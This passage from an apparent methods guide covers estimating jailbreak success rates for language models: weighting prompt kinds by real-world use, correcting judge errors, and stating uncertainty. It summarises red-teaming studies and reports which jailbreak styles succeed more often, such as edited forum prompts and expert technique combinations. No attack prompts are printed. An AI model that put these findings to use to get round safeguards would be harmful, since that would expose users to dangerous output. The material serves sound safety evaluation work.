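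The VSM depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. It would be 0.19 instead of 0.80 if they included only the six code settings that leave every letter unchanged. Someone could make the same attack look consistent or erratic by adding or removing weak settings. The paper partly addresses this with a recommendation that researchers state which settings they tested and how they weighted them in the mean.

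Union Coverage can only stay the same or grow as researchers add settings. It can grow even if the new settings are no different from the old ones, because model outputs are random and each setting gives the attacker another try. Researchers should therefore report Union Coverage with the number of settings and the number of tries at each.

The paper concludes that the three rewriting templates are complementary because their union, the share of requests on which at least one succeeds, is well above the best single template's success rate. Its figures don't show that each template suits particular requests. On Mistral-7B with three rounds, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If those successes had fallen on requests at random, the union would have been 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 93%, but it was 88%. It was also slightly below the random prediction with one and two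 rounds, and in all three comparisons on Qwen3-0.6B. To separate the effect of the templates from the effect of extra tries, researchers could run the best template three times and compare the union of those runs with that of the three different templates.

The union is useful to a developer worried about determined attackers, because the harm is the same whether an attacker succeeds by using a better template or by trying again. It does not measure how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

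### Why equal numbers per cell are a choice of weights

The company got the 30% success rate for its broad family by averaging the rates of four groups, which are 60%, 40%, 15% and 5%. This equal weighting assumes that the groups are equally common. If customers mostly send prompts from the first group, their success rate will be close to 60%, and if they mostly send prompts from the last, it will be close to 5%, even though coverage is complete in every case.

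That assumption also makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the family. The four groups come from crossing two kinds of fraud with two kinds of fiction, novels and everything else. If a colleague splits "everything else" into screenplays, fairy tales and games, there are eight groups. If success rates are the same across those three kinds of fiction, sampling equally from all eight groups gives 26% instead of 30%, although neither Model A nor its customers have changed.

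Published benchmarks make similar choices. In MLCommons version 1.0, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. Both figures are plain averages over the 11 hazards, so requests about weapons of mass destruction count as much as requests for defamatory text. Success rates ranged from 12.0% for the weakest category of attack to 35.7% for role-play and templates. If four-fifths of real attempts used role-play and the rest used a category with a 13% rate, the combined rate would be about 31%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 18%. Maple and colleagues caution that their prompts are not a random sample of each hazard. The taxonomy's prevalence figure for each kind of attack is that attack's share of the collected sources, and researchers may write about attacks that few people use.

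The earlier MLCommons paper warns that well-known jailbreaks such as role-play dominate informal collections and bias the results. That is a good reason to balance the collection when testing every mechanism, but well-known jailbreaks may deserve most of the weight in an estimate of how often real attempts succeed, because they are the easiest to find and copy.

The FAR.AI tests show that an even spread over strategies establishes little about coverage. Timm and colleagues assembled jailbreaks from 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They made two pools, each spread about evenly over the same 23 core strategies. In one pool, software chose the additional techniques at random, while in the other an experienced red-teamer chose ones that tend to work. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one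 of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Both pools covered all 23 strategies but gave rates of 6.3% and 77% for Grok 4.5, so checking coverage alone can't show which rate to use. Neither rate necessarily matches what users achieve, since few people combine techniques at random or have that red-teamer's experience. However, both pools found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in the other two models. A broad test can therefore be enough to rank models that differ greatly, even when its rates are of little use outside the test.

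The company still needs wide coverage before it can correct the proportions, because reweighting can't supply results for a group missing from the test. If fairy tales make up a tenth of customers' attempts and the test contains none, the success rate for fairy tales could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall rate is then uncertain by ten percentage points, however many novels the company tests. The company should set a minimum number of variants for every group that customers might plausibly use, including groups that its generator rarely produces.

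## Weighting variants by what people send

Once the test includes every plausible kind of prompt, the company can weight each kind by its share of real attempts. The test provides the success rate for each kind, and the company has to find the shares elsewhere. The calculation is simple, but the shares are hard to estimate because every record of what people send is incomplete and overrepresents certain people and prompts.

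### Counting some tests more than others

The following example uses new invented numbers and sorts fictional framings by how much work the sender did. Some people paste in a prompt they found online. Others edit a found prompt lightly, perhaps changing the names, and a few take only the idea and write the prompt themselves. The company has tested 1,000 prompts on Model A and has estimated how common each kind is among its customers' attempts:

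| Kind of prompt | Tests | Successes | Share of tests | Share of real attempts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 200 | 10 (5%) | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Lightly edited | 400 | 80 (20%) | 40% | 15% | 0.375 |
| Rewritten | 400 | 200 (50%) | 40% | 5% | 0.125 |

Of the 1,000 tests, 290 succeeded, so the raw rate is 29%. The rate is this high because 40% of the tests used rewritten prompts, which work half the time but which customers rarely send.

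Let tₖ be the share of kind k in the test, πₖ its share of real attempts and pₖ its success rate. Then

raw rate = Σ tₖpₖ

rate for real attempts = Σ πₖpₖ = Σ tₖ(πₖ/tₖ)pₖ.

The two sums differ only by the factor πₖ/tₖ, the population share divided by the test share. The company can therefore get the second rate from the same results by using this factor as each test's weight, a method statisticians call importance weighting. Copied prompts are four times as common among real attempts as in the test, so each counts four times. Their 10 successes become 40, the 80 successes with edited prompts become 30, and the 200 with rewritten prompts become 25. The total is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%, about a third of the raw rate.

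Copied and edited prompts can differ this much in practice. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested jailbreaks from online communities on ChatGPT after an update in November 2023. About 71% of the prompts now worked less than 10% of the time, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

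Old prompts sometimes keep working, though. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For a model like that, giving more weight to copied prompts could raise the overall rate.

Weighting makes little difference when all kinds of prompt have similar success rates. In the red-teaming exercise that Giarrusso and colleagues analyzed, impersonation and fiction made up 51% of the conversations, but the success rates of the seven families ranged only from 9.4% to 17.2%. Any weighted average of those families must fall between those two rates. The company can check this range before it spends anything on finding the shares. In its own example, the rates range from 5% to 50%, so the shares matter a great deal.

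### What the correction costs in precision

The weighted rate is less certain than a rate from 1,000 tests would normally be, because it depends mostly on the 200 copied prompts. If 15 of them had succeeded instead of 10, the weighted rate would be 11.5%. Five more successes among the rewritten prompts would hardly change the weighted rate.

An approximation by the survey statistician Leslie Kish expresses this loss as an effective sample size:

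effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each test and the sums run over all tests. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,262.5, so the effective size is 1,000,000 / 3,262.5, or about 307. The weighted rate is roughly as precise as one from 307 prompts drawn in the real proportions.

Kish's formula uses only the weights, not how much the results vary within each kind. Copied prompts almost always fail, so their results vary little. A calculation with the three actual success rates gives an effective size of about 530. Both figures assume that the tests are independent, but the company learns less from ten versions of one story than from ten different stories.

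Planning the sample sizes in advance avoids much of this loss. To make the weighted rate as precise as possible, survey statisticians sample each kind in proportion to its population share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For the company, this means testing about 670 copied prompts, 230 edited ones and 100 rewritten ones, which would cut the standard error from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8. A hundred rewritten prompts may be too few to judge how Model A handles skilled attackers, so the company might want to test more of them than this formula gives.

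### Prompts that people post

The company can look for the shares in several places:

| Source | What it counts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forums and prompt websites | Prompts that people posted | How often anyone used them |
| Votes on posted prompts | Approval from visitors | People who use prompts without voting |
| Public chat logs | Messages on services that publish conversations | People who want to stay hidden |
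| Company logs | Attempts that a filter or reviewer noticed | Attempts that looked harmless |
| Surveys | People who say they have tried | The number and content of their attempts |
| Contests | Attempts to win a prize | Casual copying |

Forums are the easiest source to search. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public data sets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared only one jailbreak, and 28 accounts kept refining and sharing theirs for more than 100 days.

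A collection like this counts each prompt once, whether thousands of people pasted it into ChatGPT or nobody tried it. How widely a prompt spread roughly indicates how much people used it. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording, and 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups lasted 42 days and were shared by two accounts, while the larger groups lasted 208 days and were shared by 24. If the company weighted all 131 groups equally, short-lived experiments would dominate its test.

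The result also depends on where researchers look. Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September more than 75% came from prompt-sharing websites. A team that followed only Reddit might have concluded that people were losing interest. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, so public collections probably contain too few of the newest prompts.

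Researchers can also disagree about which posts are jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts from this collection and kept about 900. They wanted only universal jailbreaks, so they set aside 1,036 long role-play stories written to produce explicit content. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a company studying fictional framing would want to read those stories.

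### Using votes to estimate popularity

Piet and colleagues tried to estimate which posted jailbreaks people were using, based on votes from JailbreakChat. Visitors to this website voted for jailbreaks that worked and against those that didn't. The researchers recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023. After they removed prompts that needed several turns or had no slot for a request, 76 jailbreaks remained.

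For each day, they drew ten prompts at random to simulate what users might have sent. On average, half of the draws imitated novices, who choose prompts in proportion to their net votes, and half imitated experienced users, who choose prompts in proportion to how fast they are gaining votes. Suppose there are only two prompts. Prompt A has 900 net votes and is gaining 5 a day, while prompt B has 100 and is gaining 45. Novices would choose A 90% of the time and experienced users would choose B 90% of the time, so each prompt would make up half of the sample on average.

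In the resulting 3,000 draws, different prompts dominated at different times over the ten months. Part of this pattern comes from the sampling rule, which drops a prompt from the experienced users' half of the sample once it stops gaining votes, even if people use it as much as before. The vote counts also can't show how many visitors copied a prompt without voting, or whether the 50-50 split between the two kinds of user is realistic.

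Piet and colleagues' detector provides further evidence that jailbreaks changed. They trained it on the first month of data, which also included the dated prompts from forums, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The change was gradual enough that a detector retrained every week on its own labels could keep up.

This matters for the company because copied prompts have 80% of the weight. Suppose a new prompt comes to make up half of all copied attempts and works 60% of the time. The success rate of copied prompts rises from 5% to 32.5%, and the overall rate from 9.5% to 31.5%, even though the shares of copied, edited and rewritten prompts haven't changed. The company therefore needs a separate weight for each popular prompt in the copied group, and it should date these weights and update them at every release.

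Votes give no information about base requests. Piet and colleagues filled the slots in the jailbreaks with harmful requests drawn at random from public collections, so their data can't show whether people wanted help with fraud or something else.

### What people type into public chatbots

Some research services publish their users' conversations, which show what people typed, not just what they chose to post. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections totaling 2.2 million conversations. Nearly 2 million came from two general-use collections, LMSYS and WildChat, and another 78,000 from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

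The researchers measured complexity in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, and how well a text compresses. They compared successful jailbreaks, failed attempts and normal conversations using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group tends to score higher. Across 36 comparisons, the average delta was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, which means a successful jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time.

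Creo and colleagues conclude that real attempts are no more complex than ordinary use, and that human ingenuity may limit how sophisticated they become. If they are right, the company should give little weight to its longest and most elaborate variants. But Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks shared on forums averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as regular prompts. Both findings could be right if people post their most polished prompts but type simpler ones.

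However, the chat study is hard to apply here because of how it defines a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if it also rated the model's replies as toxic. They ignored intent and technique because these are hard to measure in so many conversations. Someone who swears at a chatbot may therefore count as an attacker, while a polite request for a novel scene with usable fraud instructions doesn't count as an attempt. The study is good evidence that offensive conversations are about as complex as others, but weak evidence about fictional framing.

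The definition also affects how common jailbreaks appear to be. By the toxicity rule, 5.0% of the 2.2 million conversations were attempts. Piet and colleagues searched part of WildChat for actual jailbreaks and found 54 among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.3%. They had a model answer every prompt and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a filter flagged, so they would have missed jailbreaks that the model refused. The collections also differ, which may explain some of the gap. The company should read a sample of conversations before using either figure.

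Another problem is that Creo and colleagues chose their 103,981 conversations by taking up to 10,000 of each type from each collection, although the collections ranged from 6,399 conversations to a million. This helps with comparisons between groups, but pooled averages would need weights to describe users in general, for the same reason the company's test results do.

In WildChat, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month, while toxic replies became less common in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates. This is compatible with the turnover on JailbreakChat, because people can switch to a new prompt that is no more complex than the old one. The shares of broad categories, such as long prompts, may therefore stay useful for longer than the shares of individual prompts.

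### What companies can see in their own logs

Piet and colleagues write that user traffic from the model's provider would be the most accurate basis for a test, but they couldn't access it because of privacy restrictions. The provider can replay a random sample of its old conversations on a new model, which keeps the real mix without any weights.

Weighting variants by what people send still requires finding the jailbreaks in real conversations. In the earlier invented example, 40 of every 100,000 conversations contained an attempt. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce about 100 false alarms, more than twice the number of attempts, so someone has to read the flagged conversations.

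Attempts that go unflagged are a bigger problem, because published accounts of misuse usually begin with cases that a company has caught. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study would not include people whose requests passed for ordinary programming work. If their methods differ from those of the people Anthropic caught, the banned accounts give a distorted picture of misuse as a whole.

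Detection rates can differ widely between kinds of jailbreak. The weekly retrained detector caught 99.8% of the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' data, nearly all of which people had written. The researchers also tested it on jailbreaks from two automated methods absent from the data. Among those that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other.

If the company knows how often its filter catches each kind of prompt, it can correct the shares. Suppose the 80/15/5 split describes only the attempts that the filter flagged, and the filter catches 90% of copied prompts, 60% of edited ones and 20% of rewritten ones. Dividing each share by its detection rate gives about 89, 25 and 25, so the true split is 64/18/18, which raises the weighted success rate from 9.5% to 15.8%. The company can estimate the detection rates by running its own test prompts through the filter,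 but those tests can't measure how many attempts of an unknown kind get past it.

### Counting people instead of attempts

Surveys can reach people who never appear in a company's records. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly. In June and July 2024, about 28% of those who answered the question said they had tried to make a chatbot do something it had refused, and about half of them had done so more than once.

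Roughly equal numbers of them wanted entertainment, were curious about the chatbot's limits, or wanted specific information. One person wanted a gory scene for a book, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Many such attempts would not belong in a test of forbidden requests. Respondents may also have forgotten attempts or preferred not to admit them. The survey is mainly useful to the company as a warning that the base requests in its test may be much more serious than most requests customers send.

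The 28% figure is based on counts of people, but a few people can make most of the attempts. Suppose 99 customers each paste in a copied prompt once, and one customer sends 396 rewritten prompts. Rewritten prompts make up 80% of the attempts but come from 1% of the people. With the success rates from the example, 41% of attempts succeed, but the average customer's success rate is only about 5.5%. The company should weight by attempts if it wants to know how much forbidden material Model A produces, and by people if it wants to know how often an ordinary customer's attempt succeeds.

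### Attacks from contests

Contests supply far more attempts than most companies could collect, and some of the best-known safety tests rely on them. Gray Swan, a security company, gathers attacks in public red-teaming contests and uses them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for 78 models. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, or more than 1,200 messages each on average. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model's rules, and they did so 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of all messages.

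Few customers are this persistent, and contest participants have different aims. Gray Swan describes them in *Test Safety at Scale* as "incentivized to find what's novel", so they have less reason than customers to paste in old prompts. The organizers also decide what people attack. In a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) set 44 harmful behaviors as targets, released them in four waves and paid $171,800 in prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its contests in October 2026 with a focus on AI agents and $300,000 in prize money. If the shares of attacks change between two contests, the reason may simply be that the organizers changed what they reward.

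The choice of models in a contest also affects which attacks a tester can collect from it. NIST, which helped analyze a Gray Swan contest, reports that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A test made mostly of attacks that beat weak models could therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. Testers can check how much this affects their results if they record which model each attack first succeeded against.

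In the tracker, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps the test prompts private so that developers can't train on them. These figures help compare how well the two models resist skilled attackers but, like FAR.AI's rates, they don't estimate how often customers' attempts succeed.

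### When weighting fails

Weights can't make up for a kind of prompt that the company never tested, because the formula would divide by zero. Software may hide the problem by leaving out the missing kind and scaling up the weights of the others, which assumes that the missing kind succeeds as often as the others do.

A kind that barely appears in the test causes a similar problem. Suppose 10% of customers' attempts hide the request in an image, but the company included only two such images among its 1,000 test prompts. Each would have a weight of 50, so a single success would add five percentage points to the overall rate. Some statisticians would cap such a weight, which makes the result more stable but biases it toward the kinds that are common in the test. The company can easily make more prompts, so it should test another hundred images instead.

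Weighting also assumes that the test prompts of each kind succeed as often as the real ones. The company's rewritten prompts come from its generator, and a customer who has spent a week on a prompt may write one that succeeds more often. Adjusting the shares won't fix this, so the company would have to collect some rewritten prompts from customers or contests, test them alongside its own, and split the category if the success rates differ.

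Finally, a guessed share looks as exact in the formula as a measured one. The effective sample size of 307 reflects only the uneven weights and would be the same if the 80/15/5 split were a guess. More tests would make the weighted rate more precise but would not correct any error in the shares.

### Reporting several plausible mixes

The company should therefore calculate the rate under several mixes and give the reason for each. In the table below, Model B's success rates are 8% for copied prompts, 15% for edited ones and 30% for rewritten ones. All the numbers are invented.

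| Copied / edited / rewritten | Reason for considering this mix | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 4 / 1 | Nearly everyone pastes in a found prompt | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | Attempts that the filter flagged | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| 64 / 18 / 18 | The same attempts, corrected for what the filter missed | 15.8% | 13.2% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | Participants in a contest | 36.5% | 23.3% |

The first three rows are competing estimates for the same customers, so the company could report that between 6% and 16% of these customers' attempts on Model A succeed. It should choose the mixes before it sees the success rates, for the same reason that it fixed the family's definition in advance. It should report the contest row separately because that row describes different people, and an average of all four rows would not describe any real population.

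Which model does better depends on the mix of prompts. Model A does better when most people copy, and Model B does better when more of them write their own prompts. If Model B had the lower rate for all three kinds of prompt, it would have the lower overall rate under any mix, and the company could compare the models without knowing the shares.

Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If the managers would delay the release only for a rate above 20%, all three customer estimates lead to the same choice, and better data on the shares would not change it. If their limit is 10%, the choice depends on how many rewritten prompts the filter misses, so the company should measure that before running more tests.

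## Counting successes and stating the uncertainty

The weighted rates above are correct only if the judge labels every response correctly. In a test with thousands of responses, the judge is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes. When a jailbreak rarely works, these mistakes can outnumber the real successes. The prompts in such a test also resemble one another, so the rate is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent prompts.

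### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss a real success or flag a harmless response as a success. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it detects, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two combine:

expected measured rate = (TPR × true rate) + (FPR × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose, as an invented example, that Model A's true success rate is 1%, and the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. Among 10,000 responses, the judge is expected to flag 90 of the 100 real successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. The measured rate would then be 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged responses would be false alarms.

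At a true rate of 30%, the same judge would produce a measured rate of 28.4%, which is close enough for most purposes. At low rates, the judge's errors can also hide an improvement. If retraining halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 2.88% to 2.44%.

False alarms also accumulate when a request counts as a success if any of several responses succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if false alarms are independent and occur at rate f, the chance of at least one in K responses is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With a 2% rate and 25 responses per request, a model that refused everything would appear to comply with about 40% of the requests.

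### Correcting the measured rate

A company that knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges.

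According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge detects 60% of successes and wrongly flags 40% of failures, the denominator is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

When the success rate is low, even a good judge can leave the corrected rate very uncertain, because the company has to estimate the judge's false positive rate from a limited number of human labels. Suppose the judge flagged four of 200 responses that people labeled as failures. The estimated false positive rate is 2%, but a 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. A rate of 0.8% would give a corrected success rate of 2.3%, and any rate above 2.88% would give a negative one. Errors in the detection rate matter much less. If the judge detects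 80% of successes instead of 90%, the corrected success rate is 1.1%. The company should therefore use most of its human labels on failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a method for allocating the labels to shorten the final interval.

Some researchers instead multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This removes the false alarms but ignores the misses, so in the example it gives 0.9%. Precision also changes with the true rate. This judge's precision is 83% when the true rate is 10% but only 31% when it is 1%, so a precision estimate from before retraining would be badly wrong afterward.

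Prediction-powered inference corrects the measured rate without estimating the judge's two error rates separately. People label a random subset of the responses, and the company adds the average difference (their verdict minus the judge's) to the measured rate. Suppose people label 500 of the 10,000 responses and find five successes. The judge flagged 14 of the 500, including four of those five. The average difference is −9 in 500, or −1.8 points, which lowers the rate from about 2.9% to about 1.1%.

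Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends this approach and warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when a judge agrees well with people. In one demonstration, scores from a judge with "substantial agreement" showed a highly significant difference where none existed.

However, the judge has to be good enough to add information. In the example, the corrected rate has a margin of about ±1.3 points, while the 500 human labels alone give 1% with a margin of ±0.9 points. A newer version of the method gives a noisy judge less weight. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation for the company's judge is 0.80 when the true rate is 30%, but only 0.27 when the true rate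 is 1%.

At such low rates, a simpler remedy for false alarms is to have people read every flagged response. In a test of 1,000 responses, this judge would flag about 29.

### How accurate jailbreak judges are

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of human-labeled responses, all from older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failures as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, which comes from the paper that introduced it, but it also did best on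 the second. If the true success rate were 1%, even a 3.9% false positive rate would produce nearly four false successes for every real one.

Judges also differ in how many successful jailbreaks they miss. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that, on 596 human-labeled responses, a dedicated classifier detected 97.4% of the successes, while three general language models detected between 6% and 65%.

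*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. The researchers attacked four open models and had people label 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the printed percentages seem to be swapped. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance, and combining judges did not fix this because they often made the same mistakes.

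These accuracy figures do not apply to judges in general, because the sample excluded every response the first judge considered safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to label. They are still a serious warning about attacks that produce many responses and count as successful if even one is flagged. One such attack, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate in one comparison before the researchers corrected for precision and the lowest afterward.

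For more recent models, Timm and colleagues checked their judge against 600 human labels. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes. The company could not put these figures straight into the formula, because for two of the four models the researchers had chosen equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses to label. In the invented example, labeling 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses would make the judge's false positive rate look like 41% instead of 2%, and its detection rate like almost 100% instead of 90%. The company can avoid this by weighting the labels back to the proportions in the full test, as it did with kinds of prompt.

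The same study shows that human labels can be wrong too. The first round of labeling found five successful jailbreaks among 100 responses from GPT-5.5. When reviewers relabeled them without seeing the earlier verdicts, they found none. The researchers reviewed only the responses on which the judge and the first labeler disagreed, so any mistakes that both made are still in the data.

Maple and colleagues report much worse figures for the judge in their MLCommons benchmark: it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because they would give a measured rate of at least 37.9%, and the average with jailbreaks was 18.65%. The labeled responses were probably harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues advise against treating their absolute rates as precise. They grade each model relative to a fixed reference so that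 errors common to all models partly cancel out.

If a judge's errors differ between two models, they do not cancel out when the models are compared. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often misclassified a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as compliance, but rarely did so with other models. To compare Model A with Model B, the company therefore needs human labels for responses from both.

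### Why similar prompts count for less

Suppose the company takes 40 base requests, puts each into the tester's novel scene, and generates 25 paraphrases of each resulting prompt. It sends all 1,000 prompts once, people check the verdicts, and 30 prompts succeed. The rate is 3%. The usual formula for the standard error, which measures how much a rate would vary between repeated tests, is

standard error = √(r(1 − r) / n),

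where r is the rate and n the number of tests. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±1.1 points.

This formula assumes that the tests are independent, but if Model A complies with one paraphrase of a request, it is more likely to comply with the others. The 24 further paraphrases therefore add less information than 24 new requests would. Statisticians describe the similarity with the within-group correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results in a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m tests per group, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

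design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 1 stands for each test's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ for its covariance with the other m − 1 tests in its group. If m is 25 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. The effective sample size is then 1,000 / 5.8, or about 172, and the margin grows to about ±2.5 points.

The company can also estimate the margin directly from its results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For groups of equal size, the formula is

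standard error = √(Σ(x − mr)²) / n,

where x is the number of successes in a group and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the 30 successes fall on seven requests, with 10, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1 successes. The margin is ±2.5 points. If two requests account for 15 each, it is ±4.1 points, although the rate is still 3%.

Clustering has a large effect on standard errors in real tests. One of Miller's examples uses 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and the ten versions of a problem resemble a set of variants. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a within-group correlation of about 0.28. For groups of questions that share a reading passage, the ratio was just over 3.

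Sometimes nobody has recorded which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton et al., 2025) grouped prompts by embedding similarity and used a statistical model to infer the number of groups. In four sets of adversarial prompts, the number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the number of independent groups. The study used two small, old models, but the similarity of the prompts does not depend on the model tested. The method gives every group equal weight, so it can change the estimated success rate as well as its uncertainty.

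### Better intervals for low rates

The simple interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when successes are rare. With one success in 100 independent tests, it runs from −0.95% to 2.95%. With zero successes, it has no width and implies that success is impossible. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of sets of 100 tests will have zero successes.

The simple interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be too low by chance. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true rate for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. For one success in 100, this gives 0.2% to 5.4%. The interval extends further above the observed 1% than below it because a true rate of 4% could plausibly produce one success, but a rate can't be negative.

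To allow for clustering, the company can put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. For its 3% rate and 172 effective tests, the interval is 1.3% to 6.7%, compared with 0.5% to 5.5% for the simple method. If the managers' limit were 6%, they could wrongly conclude from the simple interval that Model A was clearly below it.

Another common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies among them. Arawjo advises against it for fewer than 100 items, after finding in simulations that its intervals are often unreliable. It also can't produce a useful interval when there are no successes, because every new sample would contain none.

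### What more paraphrases cannot show

Adding paraphrases soon stops narrowing the margin much. With 40 base requests and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 40 / 0.2 = 200. If the company wrote 250 paraphrases per request instead of 25, it would run 10,000 tests and reduce the margin only from ±2.5 to ±2.4 points. With 200 requests and five paraphrases each, it would run the original number of tests, 1,000, and get a margin of ±1.4 points.

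All these margins apply to one seed. The 1,000 prompts use the tester's novel scene, so their results cover only that trick, with other wordings and similar requests. Even a million paraphrases would not show how often fairy tales or false claims of authority work. To make a claim about jailbreaks in general, the company needs many seeds, and the number of seeds limits the claim's precision just as the number of base requests did above.

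The seeds also have to be independent. Ten prompts adapted from the same forum post may contain only one idea. Timm and colleagues make a similar point about successful jailbreaks. Ten minor variations on one technique reveal one weakness in the model, not the ten that ten different techniques would reveal.

These limits don't apply to the narrower of NIST's two measures, accuracy on a fixed set of questions. If the company only wants to know how Model A responds to these exact 1,000 prompts, it can make the estimate as precise as it likes by running each prompt more times.

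### Modeling requests, seeds, variants and repeats

A full test has several levels. The company combines base requests with seeds, makes variants of each combination and sends each variant several times. A hierarchical model estimates how much each level contributes to the differences in results. A simple version, which extends the earlier formula for framings and requests, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + request effect + seed effect + variant effect,

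where p is the per-prompt success probability and μ sets the overall level. The left side is the log-odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the effects add up to. The repeated tries then succeed or fail at random with probability p. If some seeds suit particular requests, the model also needs an effect for each combination of the two.

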